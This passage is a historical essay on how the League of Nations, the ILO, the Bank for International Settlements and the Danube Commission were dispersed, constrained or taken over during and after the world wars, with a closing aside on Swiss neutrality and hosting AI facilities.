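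Avenol was already cutting staff when Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. *Internationalism as an Organisational Practice* (Moraes, 2020) shows that falling contributions made some cuts unavoidable, but that he also used them to remove officials he considered political threats. On the day of the attack, Avenol told employees they could suspend their contracts or resign. On 15 June, the day after German troops entered Paris, he asked anyone thinking of leaving later to resign by the end of the month. In notes dictated on 25 June, his deputy, the Irish diplomat Seán Lester, complained that Avenol's circular differed from what they had agreed, according to an archive catalogue's summary (*Document Pp 274/1/469-470*, 1940).

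Two British diplomats called on Avenol on 27 June to object to the dismissals. He replied that he had 200 employees doing nothing. They warned him that dismissed staff would immediately lose the diplomatic immunities they needed to cross a war zone on their way home, according to Edwards (2013), in *The Wartime Experience of the League of Nations, 1939-47*. Dismissal thus let the head of the organization end immunities that governments had granted.

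France had signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June. On 4 July Avenol wrote to Paul Baudouin, the foreign minister of Marshal Pétain's new government at Vichy. He declared his full support for Pétain and offered to resign if the government wished. Soon afterwards he sent a French colleague, René Charron, to Vichy to suggest that France could announce its withdrawal from the League and still influence the organization during the two years before the withdrawal took effect. Baudouin replied on 13 July and welcomed the offer to resign. The ministry expected Avenol to leave within about three weeks, after settling who would succeed him.

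Moraes dates the announcement of his resignation to 25 July, and Edwards dates it to 27 July. The earlier date seems more likely because the Irish envoy in Geneva was already reporting comments on it on the 26th (Cremins, 1940, *Code telegram from Francis T. Cremins to the Department of External Affairs*).

Avenol did not say when he would leave, and tried to keep control of the League's money. He proposed a committee of three, with himself as chairman on a salary of 2,000 Swiss francs a month. He also ordered the League's South African treasurer, Seymour Jacklin, to move its funds from British and American banks to Switzerland, without giving a reason. Jacklin told Avenol that this would happen "over his dead body", and divided the money into earmarked funds that would be harder to misuse.

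On 9 August Avenol tried to use the budget to close the League. He told the Supervisory Commission that the Assembly could not meet to approve a budget for 1941, and that without one the League had no right to spend. He also refused to draft one himself. Lester called this "an argument for implied liquidation". The Commission and the Council rejected the plan, and on 20 August Avenol finally announced that he would leave on the 31st. He then went to Vichy to look for a job. Pétain received him, but Pierre Laval, the most powerful minister, refused to see him. Lester took the oath as Acting Secretary-General on 2 September. Avenol did not attend, although the staff had arranged the ceremony for a time that suited him.

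No police or soldiers forced their way into the League's headquarters in these weeks. Inviolability could not protect the League from Avenol, who had every right to enter the building, read the files and write to the bank. The League escaped partly because of ordinary administrative controls. Avenol needed the treasurer's signature to move money, the money was in several countries, and the Supervisory Commission could reject his plans. His senior colleagues also refused to help him. But the League was also lucky that the government Avenol wanted to serve had little interest in his offer.

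### What did Avenol want?

The historian Karen Gram-Skjoldager argues that Avenol tried to bring the League closer to Nazi Germany and Vichy, "basically turning the organization into a pro-Axis body". Much of the evidence is in Lester's diary, where he recorded Avenol saying that the British must be kept out of Europe and wondering what Hitler and Mussolini would want from the League. Avenol was unsure about Hitler but thought Mussolini might want a League to help balance German power. Lester also wrote that Avenol tried to get Thanassis Aghnides, his Greek under secretary-general, to approach the German consul.

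Lester is a valuable but not impartial witness. He was fighting to save the League from Avenol, and he learned much of this from colleagues because Avenol had stopped meeting him. Aghnides admitted in 1965 that he had kept no diary and was unsure of his memory, and he even placed the events in 1941.

Edwards searched Avenol's papers and the Vichy archives and found no evidence that Avenol had approached the Germans, and Avenol always denied it. But he seems to have suggested a pro-Axis League to his own government. Charron told the British minister in Bern that Avenol was shocked to learn that Vichy did not want to put the League's services at the disposal of the "New Order", the German-led Europe that the Nazis promised. Charron's account is better evidence than most of the stories from Geneva, because he was Avenol's messenger and was close to him at the time.

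Moraes thinks Avenol acted from conviction and calls his outlook "fascist internationalism", which favoured cooperation between states but not laws that would restrain them. On 1 September 1940 Avenol wrote to a colleague that the German and Italian programmes contained things one could no longer reject. In a 1944 book he proposed a European union with a court of experienced politicians rather than judges. The letter supports Moraes's view better than the book does. Avenol published the book just after the liberation of France, when he had reason to hide any fascist sympathies, and his proposed union also required members to accept Franklin Roosevelt's "four freedoms", including freedom of speech and worship.

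Edwards considers Avenol an opportunist. In a letter to Vichy on 25 July, Avenol blamed Britain for the League's decline. Two days later he sent the British foreign secretary a telegram recalling "long years of mutual confidence", so he was writing to each government what he thought it would like to read. Opportunism best fits the events of that summer. Several of his schemes would have left him with a post or control of the money, and a committed fascist would hardly have tried so hard to stay on good terms with London. Moraes is right, though, that Avenol had wanted a less political League for years, which made it easier for him to imagine one that could work under German domination.

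Avenol defended his actions as practical, telling an interviewer in 1951 that he had not wanted to keep civil servants "discredited by their idleness". He had some claim to be a technocrat, as he had been the driving force behind the Bruce Report of August 1939, which proposed a new committee to run the League's economic and social work. The historian Martin Dubin, with whom Moraes disagrees, regards that plan as a sensible attempt to save what still worked. This is plausible for 1939, but it cannot explain why Avenol tried to deny the same technical services a budget in August 1940.

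Cremins's telegram gives a simpler explanation for Avenol's departure. An unnamed source told Cremins that the resignation had a "complex history" but was "finally the result of French instruction", because France wanted to stay in the League without a Frenchman in charge. The Vichy archives largely confirm this. Vichy officials hoped to keep the League as a place where they could still meet the British, and they did not want to appear to be taking orders from Germany. But the instruction was a response to Avenol's own offer. He had asked the French government whether he should keep his international post, the kind of dependence on a national government that Article 100 of the UN Charter was later meant to prevent.

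Not everyone at the League thought the offer improper. Jacklin, who had blocked Avenol's financial schemes, later said Avenol had been quite right to make it. Lester had also offered his services to the Irish government. International officials still expected to serve their own countries in an emergency, and Avenol's real offence was trying to take the League with him.

### Lester's caretaker Secretariat

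Lester took over a very small organization, with a staff that fell from 654 in 1939 to 99 in 1943. Cremins counted four higher officials in July 1940, including Lester. By the end of 1942 the others in the top leadership had gone to London or returned to national service, but Lester stayed in Geneva throughout the war.

Lester's legal position was adequate but weak. The Assembly could not meet to elect him, so he took office with the written consent of the Supervisory Commission and remained "acting" Secretary-General until 1946. Because the Assembly had appointed the Commission, Lester thought it his duty to defer to its chairman, the exiled Norwegian politician Carl Hambro. This gave the League's leadership a weak but unbroken link to the authority of its members.

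Its first test was the budget for 1941. The Commission had to meet, and Switzerland, anxious about its neutrality, had asked it not to do so at the League's headquarters. Portugal agreed to a meeting in Lisbon in September. Members of the Commission were supposed to serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, but the governments ignored the distinction:

- Finland forbade its member, Harri Holma, to attend because it feared a German and Italian press campaign. It relented after Britain objected and agreed to keep publicity to a minimum.
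- The French member, who was governor of the Bank of France, could not come because he had joined the commission that was handling the armistice with Germany.
- Spain stopped Lester at the French border. The Spanish foreign ministry had approved his journey, but the pro-German interior minister had ordered that no League official could pass.

Lester's party gave the budget papers to Norwegian diplomats who were crossing into Spain, then went back to Geneva. The budget was not valid without Lester's approval, so he joined the discussion by telephone. Immunity from arrest did not help him, because Spain refused him entry and did not try to arrest him.

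The Commission gave the Secretariat 3.7 million Swiss francs for 1941, less than a third of its 1939 budget. The ILO received just over 3 million, a cut of 60 percent. Most of this money had to come from member governments, several of which were in exile. Jacklin moved to London in 1941, partly to press them and the Dominions to pay. American foundations also helped, including the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave $50,000 for studies of the economic failures between the wars.

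British officials had wanted the League's financial administration out of Switzerland since Avenol tried to move its funds. A Treasury report put the League's liquid assets in 1939 at about £3 million, held in London, Paris and New York. With Jacklin managing the money from London, it was fairly safe from Germany and from another attempt like Avenol's, but the British government could have interfered with it much more easily.

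### Why Princeton could offer only rooms

The League's economists began looking for a refuge before France fell. Alexander Loveday, who led them, first asked for help in early May, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *The League of Nations at IAS*, by the historian Patricia Clavin. On 11 June the Institute, Princeton University and the local branch of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research invited the League's technical services to Princeton, New Jersey, and offered them free offices.

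Avenol refused on 15 June, saying he had no legal power to transfer part of the League unless all of it had to leave Geneva. His colleagues were astonished, and Lester attributed the refusal to Avenol's dislike of the British and Americans. When British diplomats pressed him on 27 June, Avenol argued more convincingly that his experts would have no official status in the United States and so could not ask foreign governments to cooperate. He was willing to give them leave to go as private individuals.

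He raised the question of an official invitation with Harold Tittmann, the American consul general. According to *Document Pp 274/1/465-466* (1940), the catalogue summary of their conversation, he would have had to consult the League's members even if Washington agreed. The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, refused in *The Secretary of State to the Consul General at Geneva (Tittmann)*. He wrote that an invitation would make the government responsible for the work of an organization to which it did not belong. He would not accept that responsibility without the approval of Congress, which he did not think it possible to seek at that time. He also doubted that much of the American public would understand the move.

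Hull had already refused even to pass on Princeton's letter. According to *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, Thompson, a State Department official, told a Canadian diplomat that the universities were free to send it themselves. He said that an international organization would not want to settle in the United States without assurance of its independence, and that it was doubtful whether the government could give that assurance without Congress.

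The legal difficulty was real, but politics probably mattered more. Roosevelt was running for a third term in a country that had rejected the League in 1920 and was divided over the war. Clavin writes that the State Department and the White House supported the plan in private. A private invitation let them host the economists without a vote in Congress, but it gave the economists no promise of immunity.

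Avenol gave way slowly. He told Tittmann on 28 June that he would accept, but in mid-July the Southland Times' *League Invited to Go to Princeton* (1940) still described him as reluctant to move without official American approval. On 26 July The New York Times reported that he had cabled his acceptance for eight officials and their families. They left Geneva on 6 August in a bus that crashed near Grenoble. In Lisbon they waited three weeks for a ship, sleeping on a shared mattress in a public room.

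The group at Princeton grew from 11 officials to 35 by 1945. The State Department asked them to be "very discreet". Loveday did not think discretion would win them support or money, so he gave lectures and wrote for the press about economic plans for peace. His staff did useful work without official recognition, which suggests that Avenol had exaggerated the problem. They could do so because their hosts and the American government wanted them there, but they had no treaty to invoke if Washington changed its mind.

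The League's legal position in the United States caused trouble over tax. A lawsuit between the League and the US Treasury was still going on when the organization closed, so the League had to appoint a trustee to finish the case. He sent the League's last official letter to members in January 1948.

### Montreal, Washington and London

The United States was less generous to the ILO than to the League, even though it was a member of the ILO. The ILO's director, the American John Winant, asked Hull in June 1940 to let his staff move to the United States. Hull refused twice, again because he did not think Congress would agree to safeguard the organization's international status. Winant set out to plead his case in person, but in London he changed his plan and approached the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King.

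King let Winant choose a university, and Winant picked McGill in Montreal because the city could print documents in both English and French, the ILO's official languages. According to the ILO's report, the Canadian government was ready to give the organization "full status and independence as an international institution". About forty staff went to Montreal at first, compared with about 450 at the organization's height in the 1930s.

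The two groups' different requests help explain why they were treated differently. Loveday's economists could work as guests of a university, but Winant needed promises from the host government because he wanted to move an institution, with its governing body and its right to act independently of its host. Edwards adds that the State Department saw the ILO as large and potentially disruptive, because it dealt with sensitive labour questions.

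Drug-control work was easier to move to the United States. In *Memorandum by Mr. Samuel Reber of the Division of European Affairs*, Reber, a State Department official, distinguished the League's Opium Section, which he understood to be covered by Princeton's private invitation, from the Permanent Central Opium Board. The Board consisted of eight independent experts who monitored the drug trade under a treaty that the United States had joined. A small branch office did not need approval from Congress, so in early 1941 the Board's secretariat and part of the League's drug-control service opened one in Washington.

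| Staff | Destination | Host | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| League economists | Princeton, 1940 | Two research institutes and a university | Private guests |
| ILO | Montreal, 1940 | Canadian government and McGill University | Promise of full status and independence |
| Drug-control staff | Washington, 1941 | US government | Branch office, without an act of Congress |
| League treasury | London, 1941 | Britain | Existing League branch office |

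The League's High Commissioner for Refugees, Herbert Emerson, did not have to move, because his office had been in London since before the war. Being there kept him safe but cut him off from most refugees in occupied Europe until the Allies began to liberate it in 1944.

### Offices and files in German hands

The German invasion in May 1940 forced the president and registrar of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League's court, to leave The Hague, according to the Court's report for the war years. The Court had issued its last orders at the start of 1940. It moved to Geneva and lay dormant for the rest of the war, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Permanent Court of International Justice*. Its president, José Gustavo Guerrero, was in the party that Spain turned back in September.

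Moving to Geneva preserved the Court as an institution, but it had little to do because the war had left it without judges who could travel or governments willing to bring cases. Economists, by contrast, could keep writing reports in borrowed offices.

The Germans treated the League's other property inconsistently. The ILO had rented a building in Vichy as a possible refuge and stored copies of its files there. During the invasion the German army used the building as a headquarters, and officers dined in the rooms where the files were stored. The ILO later recovered the files intact. In Paris, Friedrich Berber, an official of the German foreign ministry, took possession of the League's International Institute of Intellectual Cooperation and sent some of its research files to Germany. The institute's director had made no evacuation plan. He had paid his staff, given them three months' leave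 and escaped to the United States.

Inviolability probably does not explain why the files in Vichy survived. Germany no longer belonged to the League, and its army may not have cared about records of labour law. Officials in Geneva were unwilling to rely on German restraint. They destroyed the papers of the first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, because they feared an invasion that never came.

### What the moves saved and what they cost

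Dispersal saved a few experts who would have been hard to replace. According to Clavin, the group at Princeton helped prepare the Bretton Woods conference and the 1947 trade agreement. Dispersal also kept some of the League's work going until the United Nations was ready to take it over. In 1946 the UN took on most of the League's remaining activities, and many officials in Geneva stayed in their posts as UN employees.

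The League's data survived partly because some staff stayed in Geneva. The League's library there held about 340,000 volumes and other items. During the war it still obtained official publications from Japan and the Soviet Union, and the German consulate in Geneva supplied those of the Third Reich. An office in London would have had far more difficulty getting these. As governments at war became less willing to answer the League's questionnaires, its statisticians relied more on the library to compile their international tables. The US Library of Congress also used the League's library to get European publications it could not find elsewhere.

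The organizations' neutrality suffered most. In May 1940, Frank Walters, a British deputy secretary-general, had proposed moving the whole headquarters to London. The British Foreign Office had already objected to a move to France because it would alienate neutral members. Keeping the official seat in Geneva avoided an open break with those members, but the most active staff were now in North America, where they soon took sides.

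The ILO went furthest in siding with the Allies. It had moved to Canada, which was already at war with Germany, and in October 1941 it held a conference in New York with delegates from 34 countries. Too many members were absent for it to adopt labour conventions. Instead, it backed the social aims of the Atlantic Charter, the British and American statement of goals for the peace. It held its final session at the White House, while the United States was still formally neutral. In 1942 the League's economic and financial committees also endorsed Roosevelt's aims.

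Taking sides in the war was probably worth it for the ILO. Roosevelt told the delegates that it would be "an invaluable instrument for peace", and it needed that kind of support to outlive the League. But it chose its side before knowing who would win, and if Germany had won, the Atlantic Charter resolution would have been a good reason to abolish it.

The League also became less universal, more because of the war than because of the moves. Its health office in Singapore collected reports on epidemics across Asia. By 1941 British and French colonial authorities were withholding some figures in case they revealed weaknesses to an enemy. The office closed a week before the Japanese invasion in February 1942. Its director tried to start again in Australia, but he could gather so little information that the League suspended the new bureau in November. After that, the League's health work was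 largely limited to Europe. Legal protection for the Singapore office would have made little difference, because the governments around it had stopped sharing the information it needed.

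## What did Swiss neutrality protect, and what did it demand in return?

The League's economists sailed to America in 1940, but its official seat stayed in Geneva, and the Bank for International Settlements never left Switzerland. Germany did not invade the country, so no foreign army entered either organization's offices there. But neutrality also gave the Swiss government a reason to stop both organizations from provoking Switzerland's neighbours. The law of neutrality required fairly little of this. Most of the government's demands on the League came from policy, which changed with the course of the war.

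### The duties of a neutral state

Governments wrote the main rules of neutrality at The Hague in 1907, in one convention on land war and another on naval war. The convention on land war makes a neutral state's territory inviolable. Belligerents may not move troops or munitions across it, recruit fighters there, or set up radio stations to communicate with their forces. The neutral state must not allow any of this, and it must detain belligerent troops who take refuge on its soil. Under the naval convention, a neutral government may not supply war material to either side. It need not stop private companies from exporting arms or carrying a belligerent's telegrams, but if it restricts such business, it must treat both sides alike.

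The conventions do not mention international organizations, but an organization can still cause problems for a neutral host. If one belligerent uses the organization's laboratory or transmitter for its war effort, the other will blame the host for allowing it and may use force to stop it. Immunity makes the host's position harder, because the host has to answer for a building its own police may not enter. A prudent host will therefore want some assurance about what happens inside, and it may ask for more than the law requires to avoid suspicion.

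### How Switzerland gave up sanctions

Switzerland joined the League in 1920, after the League's Council accepted in the Declaration of London that Swiss neutrality was compatible with the Covenant. The declaration excused Switzerland from military action but not from economic sanctions. The Swiss diplomatic documents in Zala and Perrenoud's *La Suisse et la construction du multilatéralisme* (2019) show how uncomfortable this arrangement became. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, Switzerland joined the League's financial and economic measures against Italy, but it banned arms exports to both countries. The ban followed the Hague rule on equal treatment, but it denied weapons to the country under attack.

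In June 1936 Haile Selassie, the exiled Ethiopian emperor, wanted to plead his case at the League and stay in his villa at Vevey, on Lake Geneva. The Swiss government agreed to let him attend as head of his delegation if the League's Council wanted him there. But he could not settle in Vevey or visit any Swiss city except Geneva, and he had to leave when the session ended. The foreign ministry told its envoy in Paris that his presence would cause difficulties with "un puissant voisin" (a powerful neighbour). This was a reasonable compromise for a host because it let the League receive a member's delegate and restricted only what he did elsewhere in the country.

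By 1938 Switzerland wanted to be released from League sanctions altogether. In May its foreign minister, Giuseppe Motta, reminded the League's Council that two of Switzerland's three great neighbours had left the League, according to *The League Council*, a press report in Papers Past. On 14 May the Council noted that Switzerland would no longer take part in sanctions in any way, and promised not to invite it to do so. Switzerland declared that it would remain a member and keep providing what the League needed to work freely on Swiss territory.

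Neutrality put Switzerland in an awkward position in December 1939, when the League was about to expel the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. Swiss opinion strongly favoured the Finns, but the government concluded that expulsion was itself a sanction under the Covenant. It therefore instructed its delegates to express their admiration for Finland and abstain.

### A League that could stay if it did nothing

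The German victories of 1940 made even membership of the League look dangerous. On 11 June Hans Frölicher, the Swiss envoy in Berlin, advised the government to leave as soon as possible, because he expected Germany to dominate the continent for a long time. He wanted the government to use its emergency powers to avoid a debate in parliament, and to tell Berlin and Rome beforehand so that they would appreciate the gesture. Withdrawal took two years, and he thought the question of the League's seat would resolve itself in the meantime.

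The government did not follow this advice. Dodis (1997), the research centre for Swiss diplomatic documents, has published part of an internal note from April 1941 that weighed the options. According to the note, true neutrality called for withdrawal from the League, because only Britain and its supporters still sustained it. But leaving would offend Britain and help those Americans who argued that Germany already controlled all of Europe.

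In June 1941 Pierre Bonna, head of the foreign ministry's division of foreign affairs, wrote that the League still existed in law but had stopped working in practice. He considered this the only tolerable situation for Switzerland while the Secretariat remained in Geneva. If the League had still been functioning, he wrote, Switzerland would have had to leave it.

Joseph Avenol, the Secretary-General until August 1940, had been accommodating towards the Swiss government. Before a trip to New York in the spring of 1939, he told a Swiss official at the League that he would halt all its activity if war broke out, whatever happened to Switzerland. The official repeated this to Bonna, who recorded it in *Notice du Chef de la Division des Affaires étrangères du Département politique*. Avenol's successor, Seán Lester, wanted the League to keep working and found the government less friendly. *Lost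 in Broadcasting* (Khodnev, 2023) cites Lester's diary for July 1941, which records that Switzerland had withdrawn postage stamps showing the League's headquarters and the ILO's emblem because Germany demanded it.

Lester also complained about money. Switzerland left the League out of its budget for 1941 and paid nothing for four years. Earlier, in December 1939, the League was dismissing staff at a month's notice, and Switzerland wanted four months' notice for its own citizens. The foreign ministry suggested delaying the 1940 contribution to put pressure on the League's Supervisory Commission. Immunity offers no remedy when a host withholds its contribution, because it protects the money an organization already has but does not require a host to pay.

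On 10 November 1944, with Germany close to defeat, the Swiss government approved payment of its arrears of 1,548,838 francs. That came to about 387,000 francs a year, or roughly 6 percent of what the Secretariat and the ILO together had available to spend in 1941. Six days earlier the economics minister, Walther Stampfli, had argued for paying. He hoped Switzerland could host at least the non-political bodies of a future League, including the ILO.

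The Swiss government had also been unhelpful in smaller matters. In May 1943 the British legation complained that Switzerland had stopped sending drug statistics to the Permanent Central Opium Board. Switzerland blamed wartime conditions, but according to the British no other country had officially refused.

### How the League lost its radio station

In 1928 the League of Nations' Assembly asked for a radio station that would give the League independent communications in an emergency. Under the League's *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council and the Secretary-General* (1930), a Swiss company, Radio-Suisse, would run the station, called Radio-Nations, in normal times. If the Secretary-General declared an emergency, the League would take exclusive control and keep the station's staff, even if the Swiss army mobilized. The station would then have the same legal status as the League's own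 buildings.

In return, a Swiss observer at the station would learn where outgoing messages came from and where incoming ones were going. The League promised to send nothing that would affect Swiss neutrality, and the Swiss government could demand an explanation from the League's Council if it thought the station was harming its essential interests. The arrangement was sensible because it gave Switzerland, which could not inspect the building, evidence of what the station was doing without giving it control.

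The agreement's weakness was that it ran for only ten years from the station's opening on 2 February 1932, and either side could end it at that point by giving two years' notice. The League itself asked to renegotiate in November 1938 because it wanted Radio-Suisse to bear more of the cost. When war broke out, Switzerland banned broadcasts over the station and its use for political messages, according to Papers Past's *Geneva Restriction* (1939), a press report from that week. Avenol, the Secretary-General, could have declared an emergency and taken over the station, but he had little reason to do so because he wanted the League to be inactive. Switzerland gave notice on 27 January 1940, six days before the deadline.

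In June 1941, Lester asked for the station to stay open another year or two. A Swiss official told him that its mere existence on Swiss soil was contrary to neutrality. Lester asked whether other governments had applied pressure, and the official said they had, "indirectly". Khodnev writes that Germany and Italy had constantly told Switzerland that a neutral country should not host the League at all. The government refused the extension, and the station closed on 2 February 1942.

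The official's claim was legally weak. The Hague rule concerns stations that belligerents set up to communicate with their forces, and the League was not a belligerent. The 1930 agreement already banned messages that would affect Swiss neutrality. Switzerland could have argued more plausibly that the League now depended on one side in the war. But it didn't need a good argument, because it was entitled to let the agreement expire.

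The League therefore had no breach to complain of. Nobody had seized its short-wave transmitter, but the League could not use it without Swiss permission. It later sold most of its equipment to Radio-Suisse to help pay the remaining staff and heat its headquarters. An organization that needs its host's permission for an essential service should secure that permission for as long as it is based there.

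### Why the Bank fared better

Switzerland treated the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) more favourably. The BIS was based in Basel, on the French and German borders. In May 1940, as Germany attacked in the west, it moved to a former grand hotel in the Alpine village of Château-d'Oex, where it stayed until October. According to the BIS, the move followed the Swiss authorities' plan for evacuating exposed border regions.

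The Bank had better legal protection than the League. Switzerland could not change the Bank's charter without other governments' consent, but it could end the radio agreement by giving notice. The Bank also had its own income, so it did not need a Swiss contribution. Its own neutrality rules limited the business it could do with belligerents.

Politics probably mattered more. The League was meant to take sides against aggressors, and Germany and Italy had both left it. But their central bankers still sat on the Bank's board alongside British ones, and both sides in the war wanted to keep the Bank open, so Switzerland could host it without angering Germany.

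Events in April 1945 support this explanation, because the Bank's strong legal protection did not help it once the more powerful side objected to what it was doing. The political situation had reversed by then, while the Bank's charter was the same. The Swiss authorities kept out the Reichsbank's last gold deposit, at Konstanz, despite the charter, although the Hague conventions did not require them to. To explain the refusal, BIS mentions only that it was late in the war. Allied pressure is the most likely reason, since Zala and Perrenoud note that the United States was by then criticizing Switzerland's trade with the Axis and threatening sanctions.

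### What a neutral host could not provide

On 19 June 1940, Lester wrote to an American colleague about German troops along the Jura, the mountains on Switzerland's border with France (*19 June 1940*). After France fell, almost every route out of Geneva or Basel crossed territory under German, Italian or Vichy control, where Swiss promises of immunity had no force.

The Bank's offices were safe, but BIS writes that it was "cut off from direct communications with many of its members". The Bank's gold shipments to Lisbon, like Lester's failed journey there, depended on Spanish permission. Mumby contrasts the League's staff in Geneva, who worked with limited resources, with the economists at Princeton, who thrived.

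The loss of the radio station was serious for the same reason. Letters, telephone calls and travellers needed a neighbouring government's cooperation, but a short-wave signal did not. Encirclement harms an organization that mainly stores things, such as gold or archives, less than one that needs constant contact with its members. A laboratory would be especially vulnerable if it depended on imported equipment and foreign data links.

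### Swiss neutrality since 2022

Switzerland no longer practises the full neutrality of 1938. After Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, it largely adopted the European Union's sanctions, according to the Swiss government's page *Neutrality Initiative*. The government considers this compatible with neutrality, and the Hague conventions do not clearly contradict this view, because they do not mention economic sanctions.

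Critics of the sanctions forced a national vote. Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reports that the organization Pro Suisse and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party launched the initiative. Their proposal would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution and barred sanctions on belligerent states, except for United Nations sanctions and measures against evasion. Opponents called it "pro-Russian", according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026).

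On 27 September 2026, 70.1 percent of voters and every canton rejected an initiative to tighten Switzerland's constitutional neutrality. Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said that the country would remain neutral and keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

An organization in Switzerland therefore cannot be sure how its host will treat a member that goes to war. A member under Swiss sanctions could also argue that the host has taken sides. But a stricter neutrality rule would not necessarily have made Switzerland a better host. When its neutrality was strictest, Switzerland closed the League's radio station and gave neutrality as the reason.

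Switzerland is now also trying to attract international work on AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) cites the International Computation and AI Network, which Switzerland launched. The network draws on the idea of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Supporters of that idea have not agreed on whether it should be a central facility, a distributed network or a way to pool funding.

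The choice would matter to a neutral host. A network of shared computers in many countries would put little on Swiss soil that a belligerent could object to. A central facility that trained advanced models would raise the same problem as Radio-Nations, particularly if one side in a war was using the models. The Hague conventions cover radio stations and telegraph cables but do not mention computers, so the Swiss government would have to decide for itself what neutrality required, probably under pressure from both sides.

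## Can a great power take over an organization by controlling its territory?

Switzerland stayed out of the Second World War, so no occupying power could reorganize the League or the Bank. The European Commission of the Danube, an international body that had run the river's mouth since 1856, was more exposed. During and after both world wars, the side that controlled the river changed the rules on who could govern it. In 1948 the Soviet Union and its allies replaced the Commission with a new one that excluded Britain and France, even though the Western governments had the better legal case.

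### An organization with courts and taxes

The powers that ended the Crimean War created the European Commission of the Danube in 1856 to clear obstacles from the part of the river that seagoing ships could use. They gave it two years, then repeatedly extended its term. It came to make its own navigation rules, levy dues, try civil and criminal cases and fly its own flag, as the international lawyer Josef Kunz describes in *The Danube Régime and the Belgrade Conference* (1949). From 1878 it was legally independent of Romania, whose territory surrounded it. Ardeleanu (2020), in *The European Commission of the Danube, 1856–1948*, calls it a "quasi-state". It also had some military backing, because each founding power could station two light warships at the river's mouths, according to a 1927 opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice.

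This did not protect the Commission when one side won a war. In May 1918, Germany and Austria-Hungary used their peace treaty with defeated Romania to abolish the Commission and replace it with one that excluded Britain, France and Italy. The Allies protested that the old treaties could be changed only with every party's consent. They won the war six months later, and the armistice forced Germany to abandon the plan. The Allies then restricted the Commission to Britain, France, Italy and Romania, leaving out Germany and Russia. Germany also had to pay the Commission 266,800 gold francs for war damage, according to the Office of the Historian's *3° Special clauses relating to the Danube (Art. 346 to 353)*, an annotated US edition of the Treaty of Versailles.

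In 1921 a conference in Paris adopted a permanent statute for the Danube. The text, in the FCDO's *Convention Instituting the Definitive Statute of the Danube* (1922), kept the European Commission at the mouth and put a separate International Commission in charge of the river from Brăila in Romania up to Ulm in Germany. Britain, France and Italy had seats on both, although none of them bordered the river. Under Article 7, the European Commission's powers could end only if all the states represented on it agreed. Article 37 gave the upstream commission's property and members the protection given to diplomats "in peace and war", nine years before the Bank's charter included a similar provision.

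### How the Commission lost its powers

Romania had resented foreign control of its part of the Danube since 1881, and in the 1930s Germany gave it an opportunity to reduce that control. In November 1936 Germany denounced the river clauses of the peace treaties and withdrew its representatives from the river commissions. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the International Commission had to leave Vienna. That August, at Sinaia in Romania, Britain and France agreed to let Romania take over most of the European Commission's work, including navigation rules, engineering, dues and the trial of offenders. Italy and Germany joined the agreement in March 1939, and Germany became a member of the Commission. The transfer took effect on 13 May, and three days later the Romanian flag replaced the Commission's at Sulina, where the main shipping channel meets the Black Sea.

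This was probably lawful, because all four members of the Commission had agreed before the change took effect, as Article 7 required. But the agreement described the changes as "rendered necessary by present circumstances". This wording suggests that the members may not have felt able to refuse, in which case requiring every member's consent was not a useful safeguard.

In September 1940, after the fall of France, Germany stopped seeking British and French consent. A conference in Vienna replaced the upstream commission with a council that excluded both countries.

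### Seven votes to three

Soviet troops reached the lower Danube in 1944. After the war, Soviet-controlled companies dominated the fleets of Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia and held most of the useful docks. A British minister told Parliament that Western ships had been "virtually excluded" since the war (Hansard, 1948). The Soviet Union therefore had most of what it wanted before anyone discussed a new treaty.

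In December 1946 the American, British, French and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to hold a conference of ten delegations on a new Danube convention. The Soviet Union, Ukraine, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia would attend as Danubian states, alongside the United States, Britain and France. By the time the conference opened in Belgrade on 30 July 1948, Communists governed all of those seven Danubian states, and Austria could attend only as an observer.

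The Western powers had largely lost when they accepted that list. In the spring of 1948, Britain wanted the four foreign ministers to have the final say over the conference's decisions, which would have given it a veto. American officials supported the idea but doubted that the Soviets would agree, according to Merrill's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1948). Papers Past's *Russia And Satellites Want Britain, France And Italy Out* reported that France proposed a two-thirds majority rule in Belgrade, then withdrew the motion after the Soviets opposed it. The rule would have made no difference, because seven votes out of ten is more than two-thirds.

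Kunz counted 57 votes of seven to three. Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the Western delegates that the door was open for them to leave, and that anything in the American draft that was not already in the Soviet one was unacceptable. He later said that he had meant only a few articles and might have been mistranslated. The chief American delegate saw this as an attempt to stop the West from walking out, and expected no real concessions (Cannon, 1948, in *The Ambassador in Yugoslavia (Cannon) to the Secretary of State*). He was right, as the final text was almost identical to the Soviet draft.

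Kunz attributed the bloc vote to Soviet domination, but that is only part of the explanation. Yugoslavia voted with the Soviet Union only weeks after Stalin had broken with its leader, Tito. Romania had wanted the Western powers off its stretch of the river for decades, and its foreign minister, Ana Pauker, told the British delegate "we don't want you again", according to Time's *Evil & the Postmaster*. The American ambassador in Moscow complained about a one-sided Soviet press report, which said the river's pre-war "bosses" had been states far from the Danube (Smith, 1948, in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). But three of the European Commission's four members under the 1921 statute were such states. The Soviet Union was exploiting a real grievance, which made it easier to present the new commission as a correction of the old one.

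Seven states signed the Danube Commission's *Convention regarding the regime of navigation on the Danube* (1948) on 18 August. It set up a single commission with one representative for each "Danubian State", defined as a state on a bank of the navigable river. This definition excluded Britain, France and the United States. Austria had to wait to join until the powers had settled its peace treaty, and the text did not mention Germany. The convention needed only six ratifications, so it could enter into force without any Western signature, and did so in May 1949.

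The American draft would have created a commission of eleven members, later twelve, that decided by a two-thirds majority, so seven votes would not have been enough. Under the Soviet text, the seven were the whole commission. The most valuable part of the river, its mouth, was mostly outside the commission's control because Romania and the Soviet Union ran it through a joint administration.

The convention still guaranteed free navigation to ships of all nations. But ships could unload only by agreement with the local port agencies, which were generally Soviet-controlled companies.

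### Had the 1921 statute lapsed?

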